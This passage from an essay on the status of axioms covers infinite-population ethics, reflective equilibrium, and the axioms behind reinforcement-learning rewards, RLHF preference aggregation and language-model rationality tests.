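A ranking can also give no value to gains for infinitely many people. The 2020 working paper *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being* derives that 1, 0, 1, 0, … is exactly as good as 0, 0, 0, …, and proves that adding people to an infinite population never makes it better. If everybody has 5, adding someone at 100 makes no difference, and adding someone at 4 may make things worse. An earlier criterion by Zuber and Asheim shows how this can happen. It lines people up from the worst off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. In 1, 0, 1, 0, … the people at 0 fill every place in the line, so the people at 1 never count.

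These verdicts are hard to defend with the argument that made strong anonymity attractive, which is that there is no natural way to match the people in different futures. That argument supports a tie between 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, because some matchings favor the first stream and others favor the second. But however you match 1, 0, 1, 0, … with 0, 0, 0, …, infinitely many people are better off in the first stream and nobody is worse off.

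*Infinite utility* (2021) points out that matchings can mislead when the populations differ. A world where everyone has 2 beats a world where everyone has 1 under every one-to-one matching, but if only one planet in a thousand is inhabited in the happier world, a total utilitarian may well doubt that it is better. That doubt doesn't arise here, because if 0 stands for a life that is neither good nor bad, the stream 0, 0, 0, … contains no good at all. Calling the two streams equal seems worse than relying on an arbitrary matching.

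But strong anonymity alone doesn't force this tie. Asheim and his co-authors show that if 0 and 1 are the only possible levels, strong anonymity, monotonicity and consistency about newcomers together allow 1, 0, 1, 0, … to be ranked higher. They grant that their conclusions may at first seem "a bitter pill to swallow", and that where the same people exist in both outcomes, the results may be further evidence that strong anonymity is too strong. Lauwers (2011), in *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, had already questioned whether the axiom suits a sequence of generations, and offered an incomplete criterion with finite anonymity instead.

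*Exploring infinite population utilitarianism under strong anonymity* (Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber) has since derived a different criterion, Strongly Anonymous Utilitarianism, from strong anonymity and other axioms, including ones about equity, separability and population. In Ramsey's problem of how much to save, this criterion leads to a stream that is both efficient and sustainable. A criterion that satisfies strong anonymity can therefore have sensible implications in a standard economic model. But strong anonymity still requires two streams to be ranked equally whenever one is a rearrangement of the other, even if everyone is better off in one of them.

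### Giving up completeness

Askell keeps Pareto and concludes that most infinite worlds can't be compared, even when they have no people in common. Her argument has four premises:

1. Strong Pareto.
2. Transitivity of the relation "at least as good as".
3. Qualitativeness: if two pairs of worlds are alike in everything except who is who, their rankings are the same.
4. The permutation principle: for any pair of worlds and any way of reassigning people to the roles in them, there is a pair of worlds with the people reassigned in that way.

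She imagines two infinite chains of islands with different inhabitants. Each island of Clement has three happy people and one miserable person, and each island of Stormy has one happy person and three miserable ones. Almost everyone would say that Clement is better. To test this, Askell sorts the inhabitants into infinite groups, A to C in Clement and D to F in Stormy, and uses the permutation principle to make a copy of each world with the other's people in it. With 1 for happy and 0 for miserable:

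| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clement | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Stormy | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy of Clement | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of Stormy | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |

Suppose that Clement is at least as good as Stormy. Stormy is better than the copy of Clement, because group E is happier and nobody is worse off. By qualitativeness, the copy of Clement is at least as good as the copy of Stormy. The copy of Stormy is better than Clement, because group B is happier. By transitivity, Clement is better than itself. If you split Clement's happy people and Stormy's miserable people into two groups each instead, the same reasoning shows that Stormy isn't at least as good as Clement. So neither is better, and they aren't equally good.

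The argument works for any two worlds that each have infinitely many people at the same high welfare level, infinitely many at the same low level, and nobody outside that range. Askell extends it to worlds that share some or all of their people. She expects almost all infinite worlds to contain infinitely many people at every possible level, in which case most pairs of them would be incomparable.

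Larry Temkin questions transitivity, arguing that different considerations can matter in different comparisons. Perhaps the layout of the islands matters when the two worlds contain different people but not when they contain the same people. Askell answers that if this were so, we should still believe that Clement is better after seeing the table, but the table makes the layout seem irrelevant. She is reporting her own reaction, which some readers may not share.

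Qualitativeness is harder to doubt. Denying it means that one world might be better than another because it contains Barack Obama rather than somebody exactly like him. Even someone who accepted that would not know how to use it to rank the islands.

The permutation principle faces a more technical objection. Some philosophers think that people have their parents essentially, so no possible world could give Bill Clinton the role of his own father's father. Askell replies that we can still compare the value of worlds that break such rules. If John is the only person in two worlds, happy in the first and miserable in the second, learning that he has different parents in the second wouldn't make us withdraw the judgment that the first is better. She adds that the copies need to match only in what matters ethically, so hair colour or street names can differ. The objection therefore remains available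 only to people who think that some essential property is also ethically important.

The remaining axiom is Pareto. The main rival view, expansionism, compares total welfare inside regions of space and time that grow at a steady rate, so it ranks Clement above Stormy. Askell tests it on two more island chains, Balmy and Blustery, which are laid out like Clement and Stormy but have the same people as each other. One infinite group is happy in both Balmy and Blustery, another is miserable in both, and a third is miserable in Balmy but happy in Blustery. Expansionism ranks Balmy higher because happy people are more densely packed there, although infinitely many people are worse off in Balmy and nobody is better off.

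Someone can still reject Pareto by holding that experiences matter but that it makes no difference whose they are. If the same infinitely many people each live for one happy day in one world and 100,000 happy days in another, both worlds contain infinitely many happy days, so on this view the longer lives may add nothing. But anyone who holds this view then needs a way to compare infinitely many good and bad experiences, and the obvious way is by location, which leads back to expansionism.

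Askell therefore responds to Clement and Stormy as Savage did to Allais's gambles, by keeping the axioms and changing the verdict. She has a better reason than he had, because Clement contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, so its inhabitants could move between islands until every island had three miserable people and one happy one, without any life going better or worse. Keeping the axioms leaves her unable to rank most choices with infinite consequences, and she argues that this is a problem for theories of right action generally, including those that don't judge acts by their results alone.

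## Whether axioms express judgments about cases

Askell kept the axioms and gave up the verdict that Clement is better than Stormy, whereas Allais kept his verdicts on the gambles and gave up the axiom. Which response is sensible depends partly on what an axiom is, and there are at least three accounts of that.

### Three accounts of an axiom

The cook in the toy example could have three quite different reasons for the rule f(m + n) = f(m) + f(n).

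She may have tasted soups with one, two and three pinches of salt, noticed that each pinch added about 3 points, and written the rule down as a short record of what she found. On the *summary account*, axioms are records of this kind.

She may instead have tasted nothing and believe that an ingredient makes the same difference every time you add it. On the *principle account*, an axiom is a judgment in its own right about a general statement, not about any case.

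On the *purpose account*, people stipulate an axiom because they need a measure for some job, and the axiom is good or bad only for that job. For example, a cook who wants to know how much to spend on salt needs a measure that counts forty pinches as forty times one. Forty pinches cost forty times as much, whatever they do to the soup.

Suppose an axiom conflicts with someone's firm verdict on a case. If the axiom is a summary, she should normally give it up, because its only support comes from other verdicts. She needn't do so over a single verdict, just as a cook whose rule rests on two hundred tastings may reasonably doubt one odd result. If the axiom is a separate judgment, she can give up either the axiom or the verdict, depending on which she holds more firmly, and she may go on feeling torn. If it is a stipulation, she doesn't have to give up either. People with the original purpose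 keep the measure, and people with another purpose choose other axioms, perhaps before any troubling case appears.

| Axiom | Troubling case | What gave way | Did the measure survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Allais's Gambles 1 and 4 | For Savage, the choice of Gamble 4; for Allais and others, independence | Yes, alongside several rivals |
| Additivity, between players | The right-glove owner's 8 out of 12 | Additivity, in favour of other axioms | Yes, since Young derived it without additivity |
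| Additivity, between a model's inputs | An input that settles the output but scores 0 | The characteristic function, and with it additivity across models | The formula did, but the scores changed |
| Grouping | None at first | The kind of average, or the weights | Yes, for codes and much else |
| Strong Pareto with strong anonymity | A rearrangement that makes people better off | Usually strong anonymity | No numerical measure exists, even with finite anonymity |

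The summary account best fits Allais and the critics of SHAP, who treated their verdicts on small examples as evidence against a general rule. It fits the grouping axiom poorly, because Rényi, Havrda and Charvát, and Tsallis all changed that axiom though no verdict on a particular case counted against it, as one would expect on the purpose account.

The summary account also gives no guidance about infinite populations. Strong Pareto and strong anonymity are consistent in every finite population, so verdicts on finite cases give no reason to prefer either. Yet most economists had a definite opinion about which to weaken.

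The principle account fits every row of the table, but mainly because it allows for any outcome. Better evidence for it would be signs that people believed an axiom for reasons other than the cases it got right. Samuelson is the clearest example, because all his recorded reasons for accepting independence were general. The Ohio participants are a weaker example, because although most of them accepted independence before seeing any gambles, some also accepted its opposite, so part of their acceptance was just willingness to agree.

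### The argument from surprise

There is a quick argument against the summary account:

1. If an axiom only summarised a person's judgments about cases, she would already have made every judgment that follows from it.
2. Working out its consequences would then never surprise her.
3. The consequences of these axioms did surprise people, including some who had helped to formulate them.
4. So the axioms don't just summarise judgments about cases.

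The first step is wrong as it stands, because a summary usually covers more cases than the ones it was drawn from. The cook's rule only summarizes what she has tasted, which is up to three pinches, but it also applies to forty, and the result there will surprise her.

Someone could repair this step by saying that the axiom summarises the judgments she *would* make if anybody asked her. But then the second step fails, because people don't always know what they would say. Savage could have worked out in a few minutes that his theory ruled out choosing both Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, but he didn't know that he would choose them until Allais asked him.

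People can also hold judgments without seeing what they jointly imply. Basu and Mitra's impossibility theorem concerns two of the same axioms as Diamond's, but it came almost forty years later. The result would have been just as hard to see if each axiom had been an exact record of someone's verdicts. It was surprising because the proof was difficult, so the surprise is not evidence about where the axioms came from.

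Accepting each axiom also doesn't mean accepting the whole set. Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of four axioms. If her doubts about them are unrelated, she should be only about 66% confident that all four are right. So a person can like each of Shapley's axioms, dislike the 8 out of 12 that they imply for the owner of the right glove, and reasonably suspect that one of the axioms is wrong without knowing which.

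Contradictory axioms require a bigger change of mind. Strong Pareto and strong anonymity can't both be right, so her confidence in the two can't add up to more than 100%. If she began with 90% in each, she has to lower the total by at least 80 percentage points, but the arithmetic doesn't determine how much to take from each.

The argument from surprise therefore fails. How people respond to the surprise is more informative. Savage kept his axiom and corrected the awkward verdict, without weighing it against the verdicts that agreed with the axiom. This suggests that he believed the principle separately from his judgments about cases. But the replication principle for diversity owes most of its appeal to the plague and island examples, so the summary account may be right about that axiom and wrong about independence. Two people may even hold the same axiom differently, one as a summary of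 cases and the other as a separate principle.

### Adjusting principles and cases together

A person who believes both an axiom and a verdict that contradicts it needs a way to choose between them. Moral philosophers usually use reflective equilibrium, the method that Goodman described for rules of inference and Rawls later named. You start from your judgments, look for principles that fit and explain them, and revise whichever side seems less credible until the two agree.

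Rawls admitted only *considered* judgments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as those you make when you are reasonably well informed, aren't scared or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose from the answer. Neither of Savage's verdicts on Gamble 4 clearly qualifies. He gave the first over lunch, and he had a theory to defend when he replaced it.

In the narrow version of the method, you fit principles to your initial judgments and only smooth out irregularities, which comes close to treating an axiom as a summary of those judgments. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, you also consider rival principles, the arguments for each, and any relevant science. Every judgment is open to revision, and Rawls called even our firmest convictions "provisional fixed points".

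Mongin points out that Savage's response to Allais was a simple form of reflective equilibrium, because Savage examined only himself and tested a single rule he already knew. In the experiments of the 1960s and 1970s, people usually chose before hearing of any rule, and the experimenter had to judge from outside whether they had reached an equilibrium.

Critics complain that the method permits almost any outcome. Two people can follow it carefully and end up with different principles, and so can one person at different times. Someone who begins with an unshakeable conviction that morality requires killing at random might still hold it at the end. The philosopher Joseph Raz concluded that this is just the usual philosophical argument rather than a method.

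T. M. Scanlon, who defends reflective equilibrium, accepts much of this complaint. But he says the method rules out treating any class of judgments as justified in advance or leaving any class out. For axioms, that excludes always favoring the axiom or always favoring the judgment about the case. He also denies that we have to regard someone else's principles as justified just because they reached them conscientiously. We can trace where our reasoning and theirs diverged, and ask who made the better decision at that point.

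The critics seem right that the method can't choose between Savage and Allais, since both could be in equilibrium. But it does rule out some positions, because nobody can reach equilibrium while holding the self-contradictory opposite of independence, or strong Pareto and strong anonymity together.

A more worrying problem is that the outcome can depend on the order in which someone considers the judgments and the axiom. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, analyse framing effects, where people choose differently when the same problem is presented differently. They model a person who considers propositions in sequence. Suppose she finds three plausible: that she should take Gamble 1, that she should take Gamble 4, and that independence is correct. Any two are compatible, but all three together are not. If she accepts each one unless it contradicts what she has already accepted,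 she always rejects the last. Independence comes last in two of the six possible orders, so whether she sides with Savage or Allais can depend on the order in which she is asked.

Real people's judgments about cases also depend on order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2015 experiment in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found such effects among professional philosophers. Neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced them. Defenders of the method reply that people can learn about these effects and allow for them, for example by reviewing the same propositions in another order. Such a review would at least reveal the problem, but it wouldn't determine which of the three to reject.

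Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, added the condition that a background theory gives a principle extra support only if the theory rests partly on something other than the judgments the principle already fits. He called this an independence constraint, but it is unrelated to the independence axiom. Shannon's formula does well by this standard, because it would still give the limit on code length if nobody found grouping plausible. The argument from broken plans to the independence axiom does less well, because its premise about past risks is close to what Allais denied.

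### Axioms as persuasion

Gilboa and colleagues think axioms are useful to economists mainly as rhetoric, meaning arguments that really convince people and that those people might use themselves. Between 1948 and 1951, for instance, economists were deciding whether to base their theories of risk on expected utility. They couldn't compare how well the theories worked, because nobody had developed them yet, so they argued about axioms.

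Gilboa and colleagues also suggest that a persuasive set of axioms works like a framing effect, since the same rule can seem unreasonable in one form and compelling in another. In the case of the Shapley value, for example, efficiency, symmetry and Young's strong monotonicity together imply additivity. But strong monotonicity sounds like a fairness requirement, because it pays people according to what they contribute, while additivity sounds like bookkeeping, because it adds up shares across games. Someone who accepts the first three axioms but rejects additivity can't tell from their wording that she has contradicted herself.

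This makes it risky to treat the appeal of an axiom as evidence for the formula. Using Young's theorem, she can reason from the attractive axiom to the 8 out of 12 in the glove game, or from her dislike of that division to the conclusion that a player's share shouldn't depend on that player's contributions alone.

Gilboa and colleagues call a person's behavior rational if she doesn't want to change it after seeing it analyzed. They distinguish between objective rationality, the ability to convince others that you are right, and subjective rationality, the ability to face their criticism without being convinced that you are wrong. By these definitions, Savage and Allais were both subjectively rational, but neither was objectively rational towards the other.

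They have another example that counts against the view that axioms of this sort just summarize what people do. Economists readily accept the rule that anyone who believes p, and believes that p implies q, should also believe q, although they know that everybody sometimes breaks it. But they wouldn't accept an axiom that people in this position believe q is false, even with an allowance for exceptions. They would want a psychologist to find out when people make the mistake, and why. Axioms like the first rule could still summarize what people approve of, case by case.

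The two sides at the Paris conference may also have had different ideas of what an axiom claims. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, argues that Savage, like von Neumann and Friedman, used generalised characterisations, whereas Allais, like Samuelson and the economist William Baumol, wanted exact descriptions, in which every axiom is an empirical claim that observations can refute directly. If so, the gambles could be decisive by Allais's standard but a tolerable exception by Savage's, which would help explain why the two never agreed.

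But this doesn't fit Allais or Savage very well. Mongin replies that Allais was asking what a rational man should choose, not what people actually choose. Someone who treats axioms as rough characterisations can accept an exception, but Savage changed his own choice to remove one. Dietrich and colleagues quote Savage as saying he would mainly use his axioms "to police my own decisions for consistency". Grouping Samuelson with Allais is also odd, since by 1952 Samuelson was defending expected utility only as a standard of rationality.

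Part of Heukelom's contrast still holds if we replace observations with verdicts. Allais was willing to treat a clear verdict on one pair of choices as refuting a general rule, and Savage was not.

### Whether each part has a value of its own

Critics of independence and critics of additivity across games made much the same complaint. Allais wrote of "complementarity" between the chances in a lottery, and Luce and Raiffa objected to treating a combined game as two separate ones. In both disputes, the defenders seem to assume that you can value each part separately, whatever comes with it.

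*The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility* (Roth 1977) shows that a person's utility for playing a game equals her Shapley value in that game if and only if she is neutral to two kinds of risk. She is neutral to ordinary risk if tossing a coin to decide which of two games to play is as good to her as playing one game in which every group earns the average of what it earns in the two. Strategic risk is the uncertainty about how she will fare against the other players. If she is neutral to it, bargaining over 12 with one indispensable partner is as good to her as getting 6 for certain.

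Additivity then follows from expected utility and neutrality to ordinary risk. Let v and w be any two games, and let a game in which nobody earns anything have value 0.

1. A coin toss between the combined game v + w and the game with no earnings is worth half the value of v + w.
2. A coin toss between v and w is worth half the value of v plus half the value of w.
3. In both tosses, every group earns on average half of what it earns in v + w. Someone neutral to ordinary risk therefore finds the tosses equally good.
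4. So the value of v + w is the value of v plus the value of w.

If v is the glove game and w is the bonus, both tosses are worth 6 to the owner of the right glove under the Shapley value. The first is worth half of 12, and the second is worth half of 8 plus half of 4.

The first two steps need independence, but independence isn't enough for the third. Suppose the owner of the right glove expects what the nucleolus gives her, which is 12 in the glove game, 4 in the bonus game and 12 in the combined game. She then values the first toss at 6 and the second at 8. She isn't neutral to ordinary risk, but she can obey every axiom of expected utility.

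The two axioms therefore share an idea, but you can accept one without the other. The idea is also easier to defend for lotteries, where you never receive both parts, than for combined games, where people play both. So someone persuaded by Samuelson's argument for independence can still agree with Luce and Raiffa.

The overlap makes the evidence from these disputes weaker than it looks. If people doubt both axioms because they doubt that parts have separate values, the two disputes aren't fully independent evidence that axioms in general are unreliable.

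### Axioms that have lasted

A larger problem with generalising from these episodes is that they were chosen because people contested the axioms, so they can't show how often axioms fail. Four failures would be a rate of 80% among five axioms but 0.1% among four thousand. Choosing episodes this way should also favour the summary account, because it selects occasions when an axiom ran into trouble. That makes it more telling that, even in this sample, grouping changed without a troubling case.

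Some axioms have lasted much better, including dominance, which rules out choosing a plainly worse lottery. Allais kept it when he rejected independence. Gilboa and colleagues report Peter Fishburn's 1978 result that any formula that weights the probability of each prize separately violates dominance, unless the weights are proportional to the probabilities, which makes the formula equivalent to expected utility. They regard dominance as a good argument for the 1992 version of prospect theory over the simplest extension of the 1979 version, because experiments on gambles with many prizes were too noisy to decide between them.

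The theory of entropy has kept the symmetry axiom. Shannon's, Rényi's and Tsallis's measures all stay the same when you reorder the probabilities. Most theories of choice under risk still include transitivity, although people violate it in some experiments. Gilboa and colleagues count preference reversals, in which people choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down, among the best-known violations.

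They also recall Tversky's saying, "show me the axiom and I'll design the experiment that refutes it". If he was right, people violate every axiom about choice in some case, and the number of known violations mostly reflects how hard experimenters have looked. The axioms that lasted would then be those that people still wanted to obey after seeing the violations.

A fair sample would have to be drawn from theorems instead of disputes. Someone could list every characterisation theorem that certain journals published in certain years, pick some at random without knowing what became of them, and follow each for the same number of decades. They would need to record whether each change corrected a verdict, redescribed a case, narrowed an axiom or replaced it, and whether a case, a contradiction or a new purpose prompted it. Obscure axioms would need as much scrutiny as famous ones, because an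 axiom may go unrevised only because nobody has tested it.

Even then, the failure rate would depend on how theorists had divided up their assumptions. Shapley's rule follows from four axioms in the usual list and from three in Young's. Someone who rejects the rule because of the glove game could blame additivity in the usual list and strong monotonicity in Young's, so the same objection would count as one failure in four or one in three.

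## Objectives for AI systems specified by axioms

In reinforcement learning, a program gets a number called a reward after each step and learns to maximize its expected total reward. Designers often discount later rewards so that an endless series has a finite total.

Someone has to turn a goal into these numbers. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that any goal can be expressed as maximising expected total reward. Theorists have since worked out which axioms a person's preferences must satisfy for the hypothesis to be true, and independence is one of them.

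### The axioms behind a reward function

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories. A history is a record of everything the program has observed and done up to some point. The paper proves that a reward function and a discount can represent the preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the expected utility axioms of completeness (the person can compare any two lotteries), transitivity, independence and continuity. Under the fifth, temporal γ-indifference, adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

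The four familiar axioms give every history a utility. The reward for a step could then simply be the utility it adds to the history so far, but working that out might require a perfect memory of everything that came before. The fifth axiom removes the problem. If a history begins with step t and continues with h, its utility is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

so the reward r depends on the step alone. Bowling and colleagues have also put the theorem into Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the same axioms to lotteries over total reward, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) leaves open what other assumptions could connect rewards with preferences.

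If histories record only how much money a person ends up with, someone who stands by both of Allais's choices violates independence, so no reward function over those outcomes represents her preferences. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence that people are irrational by saying that expressing a goal is different from how people behave while pursuing it. That is a fair answer about people who break the axiom by mistake, but Allais thought a rational person would want to make the choices he described.

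Histories can record the option the person turned down as well as money, though, so a designer can subtract a penalty when the person ends up with nothing after refusing a certain 100 million. Suppose the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million are 0, 0.85 and 1, and the penalty is 0.7. Gamble 2 is then worth 0.8495, just less than Gamble 1's 0.85, while Gamble 4 is worth 0.10 and Gamble 3 is worth 0.0935. As with the redescription that Koch and colleagues used, independence no longer connects the two choices, so the designer has to choose the size of the penalty on other grounds.

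Independence also excludes some goals that engineers use. Suppose an automated taxi should earn as many fares as possible while keeping expected complaints to at most one a day. Plan A brings 10 fares and 1 complaint a day. Plan B brings 20 fares and 2 complaints, which breaks the limit, so Plan A is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the taxi follows its plan or stays in the garage. Plan A then averages 5 fares and half a complaint, and Plan B averages 10 fares and 1 complaint. Both are within the limit, so Plan B is better. Mixing both plans with the same third option has reversed the preference, which independence forbids.

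Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure and conclude that such limits don't always respect their notion of a goal. A taxi company could equally conclude that the axiom is too strong. Or it could give up continuity so that it could rank safety strictly above speed, in which case no amount of time saved would make up for any extra danger. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for such strict priorities.

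### A cliff and a coin toss

Pitis (2019) gave an earlier set of seven axioms, including independence, in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. Pitis declines to argue for the merits of the classical axioms except asymmetry, which says that you can't prefer p to q and also q to p. The axioms lead to a discount that can vary with the situation and the action, whereas most designers use a fixed one.

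In one example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and it can jump down a level but can't climb back. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. These values look reasonable and are consistent with all seven axioms. But if the discount is fixed at 0.9 per step and the rewards are chosen to value the best routes correctly, the high path comes out at −30 and the middle path at −20, which reverses their order. Any other fixed discount also reverses it. The example therefore counted against the usual formula, and its replacement was derived from the axioms.

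Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, examined a common practice that violates the independence axiom. Many programs get a bonus for choosing unpredictably, equal to a weight times the Shannon entropy of their choice. Suppose two actions are worth 10 each. If the environment tosses a fair coin to decide between them, the result is worth 10. If the program tosses the coin itself, a bonus with a weight of 1 raises the value to 10.69 (using natural logarithms), even though the outcomes and their probabilities are the same.

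Pitis keeps the independence axiom but applies it only to what the environment decides. A program that makes the choice itself can still adapt, so an option may be worth more than a fixed lottery over its results. This supports the restriction but doesn't establish that the extra value should equal the entropy. Pitis needs further axioms about the program's own choices to establish that.

One of these is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different axiom from independence despite its name. Under this axiom, adding or removing other options must not change how many times likelier a program is to pick one action than another. Pitis also gives a case against it. Suppose a language model has eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Under the axiom, the model gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of about 91% and the one distinct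 answer about 9%. The remedy is to group similar answers and apply the axiom only within each group. Economists had known about the problem since 1960, when Gérard Debreu raised it about human choices.

### Rewards that never end

A program that runs forever receives an infinite stream of rewards, so Pareto and anonymity can conflict for its objective as they can for an infinite population, with moments in place of people.

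With a discount of 0.9, the reward stream 1, 0, 0, … is worth 1 and the stream 0, 1, 0, … is worth 0.9. The two differ only by a swap of two moments, so discounting violates finite anonymity. Designers who want finite anonymity can use the long-run average reward instead. But the average of 1, 0, 0, … over n steps is 1/n, which shrinks to zero, so this stream ties with 0, 0, 0, … despite being better at one moment and worse at none. The average therefore violates strong Pareto. It also violates weak Pareto, since 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … is better than 0, 0, 0, … at every moment and also has a long-run average of zero.

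Bowling and colleagues compare policies by applying the catching-up criterion to their expected rewards. Without a discount, the criterion satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, but it leaves some policies unranked. If one policy's rewards repeat 1, 0, 0, 1 forever and another's repeat 0, 1, 1, 0, the policy with the higher total keeps changing. Completeness, which they require for finite histories, therefore doesn't extend to policies that run forever.

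In the 2019 paper, Pitis handles the infinite future with the axiom of horizon continuity. If you follow one plan for n steps and then switch to another, the value must approach that of never switching as n grows. So as a single reward of 1 is delayed further, its value must approach that of no reward. But under finite anonymity the reward is worth the same whenever it arrives, so even an immediate reward would be worth no more than none, which contradicts strong Pareto. Accepting horizon continuity and strong Pareto therefore means giving up finite anonymity, though neither axiom mentions impartiality.

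This matters a great deal when the rewards represent the welfare of people who live at different times, but hardly at all for a program that plays chess.

### Axioms for learning from human feedback

Developers of language models seldom write a reward function by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of responses, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the model learns to produce responses with high rewards. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judge this method by two axioms from the theory of voting:

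- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward function can produce that ranking, it does.

They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. The usual training method picks the weights that minimise a penalty for disagreeing with people's choices. Ge and colleagues prove that it violates both axioms for a wide class of penalties, including the standard one, called Bradley–Terry. Their example has six responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that four are enough. For instance:

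| Response | First feature | Second feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 0.867 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 0.539 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 1 | −0.001 |

Two thirds of the people rank the responses A, B, D, C, and the rest rank them D, C, B, A. Everyone prefers D to C, but training produces weights of about 0.0033 and 0.0021, which rank C above D. Ranking these two in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the training loss because their features are nearly the same, and the weights depend mainly on the larger disagreements. Weights of 1 and 2 would have produced the majority's ranking and satisfied both axioms.

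Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, which fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some set of weights could put there and chooses the one that wins the most majority contests. It never overrules a unanimous preference. In the example, it gives A, B, D, C. The rule violates another axiom, separability, which requires that if two groups separately get the same ranking, they also get it when combined. Ge and colleagues say that they were trying only to provide a way of comparing existing methods, not to outperform them.

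Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both axioms can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree rather than a weighted sum. Pareto optimality can also fail for simple neural networks of any fixed width. They show that Pareto optimality holds for weighted sums if the data are changed so that the differences between the compared responses are all the same size and point equally in every direction, but majority consistency can fail even then.

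Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often this happens in practice. Groups of five people ranked statements that a language model had written about political and social questions. Bradley–Terry training reversed 2.2% of the groups' unanimous preferences and 22.7% of their majority preferences. A method that the researchers built around the axioms reversed 0.4% and 1.7%. But both methods were tested on the preferences they had been fitted to, so the results are little evidence of which would do better on new statements.

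Allowing each response to have any reward restores Pareto optimality but brings back the problem with paraphrases. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by the Borda rule, which scores each response by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen rival. Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y, so X ranks first. If a slightly clumsier paraphrase of Y is added, X still wins 60% of its comparisons, but Y wins 40% against X and 100% against the paraphrase, an average of 70%. Y now ranks first, even though people's preferences between X and Y haven't changed.

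### Eckersley's case against a single objective

Better training wouldn't satisfy Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, who argues that systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have one complete ranking of outcomes at all. The argument relies on impossibility theorems from population ethics. The simplest, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, works roughly like this:

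1. Some population of very happy people, say ten people at welfare 100, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Raising the ten to 101 and adding any number of people at 0.5 doesn't make things worse.
3. If enough people are added, it is at least as good for everyone to have 1 instead.
4. It is better still if everyone has 2.

Steps 2 to 4 imply that a huge population at 2 is better than the original ten people. This contradicts step 1, because a life at 2 is still barely worth living. Every complete ranking therefore violates at least one of the four conditions.

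Eckersley adds that learning the objective from people doesn't help. A complete ranking learned this way also violates one of the conditions, and people's own answers will reflect the same conflict. Eckersley suggests leaving some outcomes unranked or giving each comparison a probability, but neither removes the conflict altogether. The first requires leaving at least two of the four comparisons open. The second gives at least one condition at least a 25% chance of being violated, because every complete ranking violates something and the four chances therefore add up to at least 100%.

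Some philosophers remove the contradiction by allowing one axiom to be violated. They accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that view into a machine while people disagree so much. But any choice the machine makes, including doing nothing, will favour somebody's view. Eckersley admits that none of the fallbacks, such as asking a human or choosing at random, is ideal.

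Using probabilities can also make a system's choices circular. Suppose each of the four conditions has a 75% chance of being right. A system that always picks the option more likely to be better will move from the ten people to the larger mixed population, then to everyone at 1, then to everyone at 2, and back to the ten. It could avoid this by averaging over the possible rankings, if their utilities are comparable, but it would then have a single complete ranking again. Eckersley's other suggestion, to act only when one option is ahead by a wide enough margin and otherwise ask for help, avoids the cycle.

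Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, warn that some impossibility theorems are too specific, or rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use. Arrhenius's theorem concerns comparisons between populations of different sizes, which most software never has to make. Eckersley's best examples are systems that do affect who lives and for how long, such as those that allocate medical care. The more general complaint doesn't need the theorem, because someone could already reject the completeness axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can only encode goals that leave nothing incomparable or incommensurable.

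### Whether language models satisfy independence

Language models also make choices that nobody specified with a reward function over money, and researchers have begun to test those choices against the axioms. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) evaluates models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses six measures and finds that models largely satisfy them, though independence of irrelevant alternatives is consistently the weakest. That axiom concerns paraphrases rather than mixtures, so the finding doesn't settle whether models would make Allais's choices.

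Even a model that did make them might not be violating independence. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes that the pattern alone doesn't show which axiom is violated, because on Levi's analysis someone can keep independence and give up ordering. Noise is another possible explanation. A language model usually samples its answers from a probability distribution, so its choices may vary more when less is at stake, like those of the person in the common ratio experiments. Experimenters can at least test for this by asking a model the same question a thousand times, which would tire a human subject.

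Passing such a test would show only that a model's preferences are consistent, because a model could satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still rank terrible outcomes highest.

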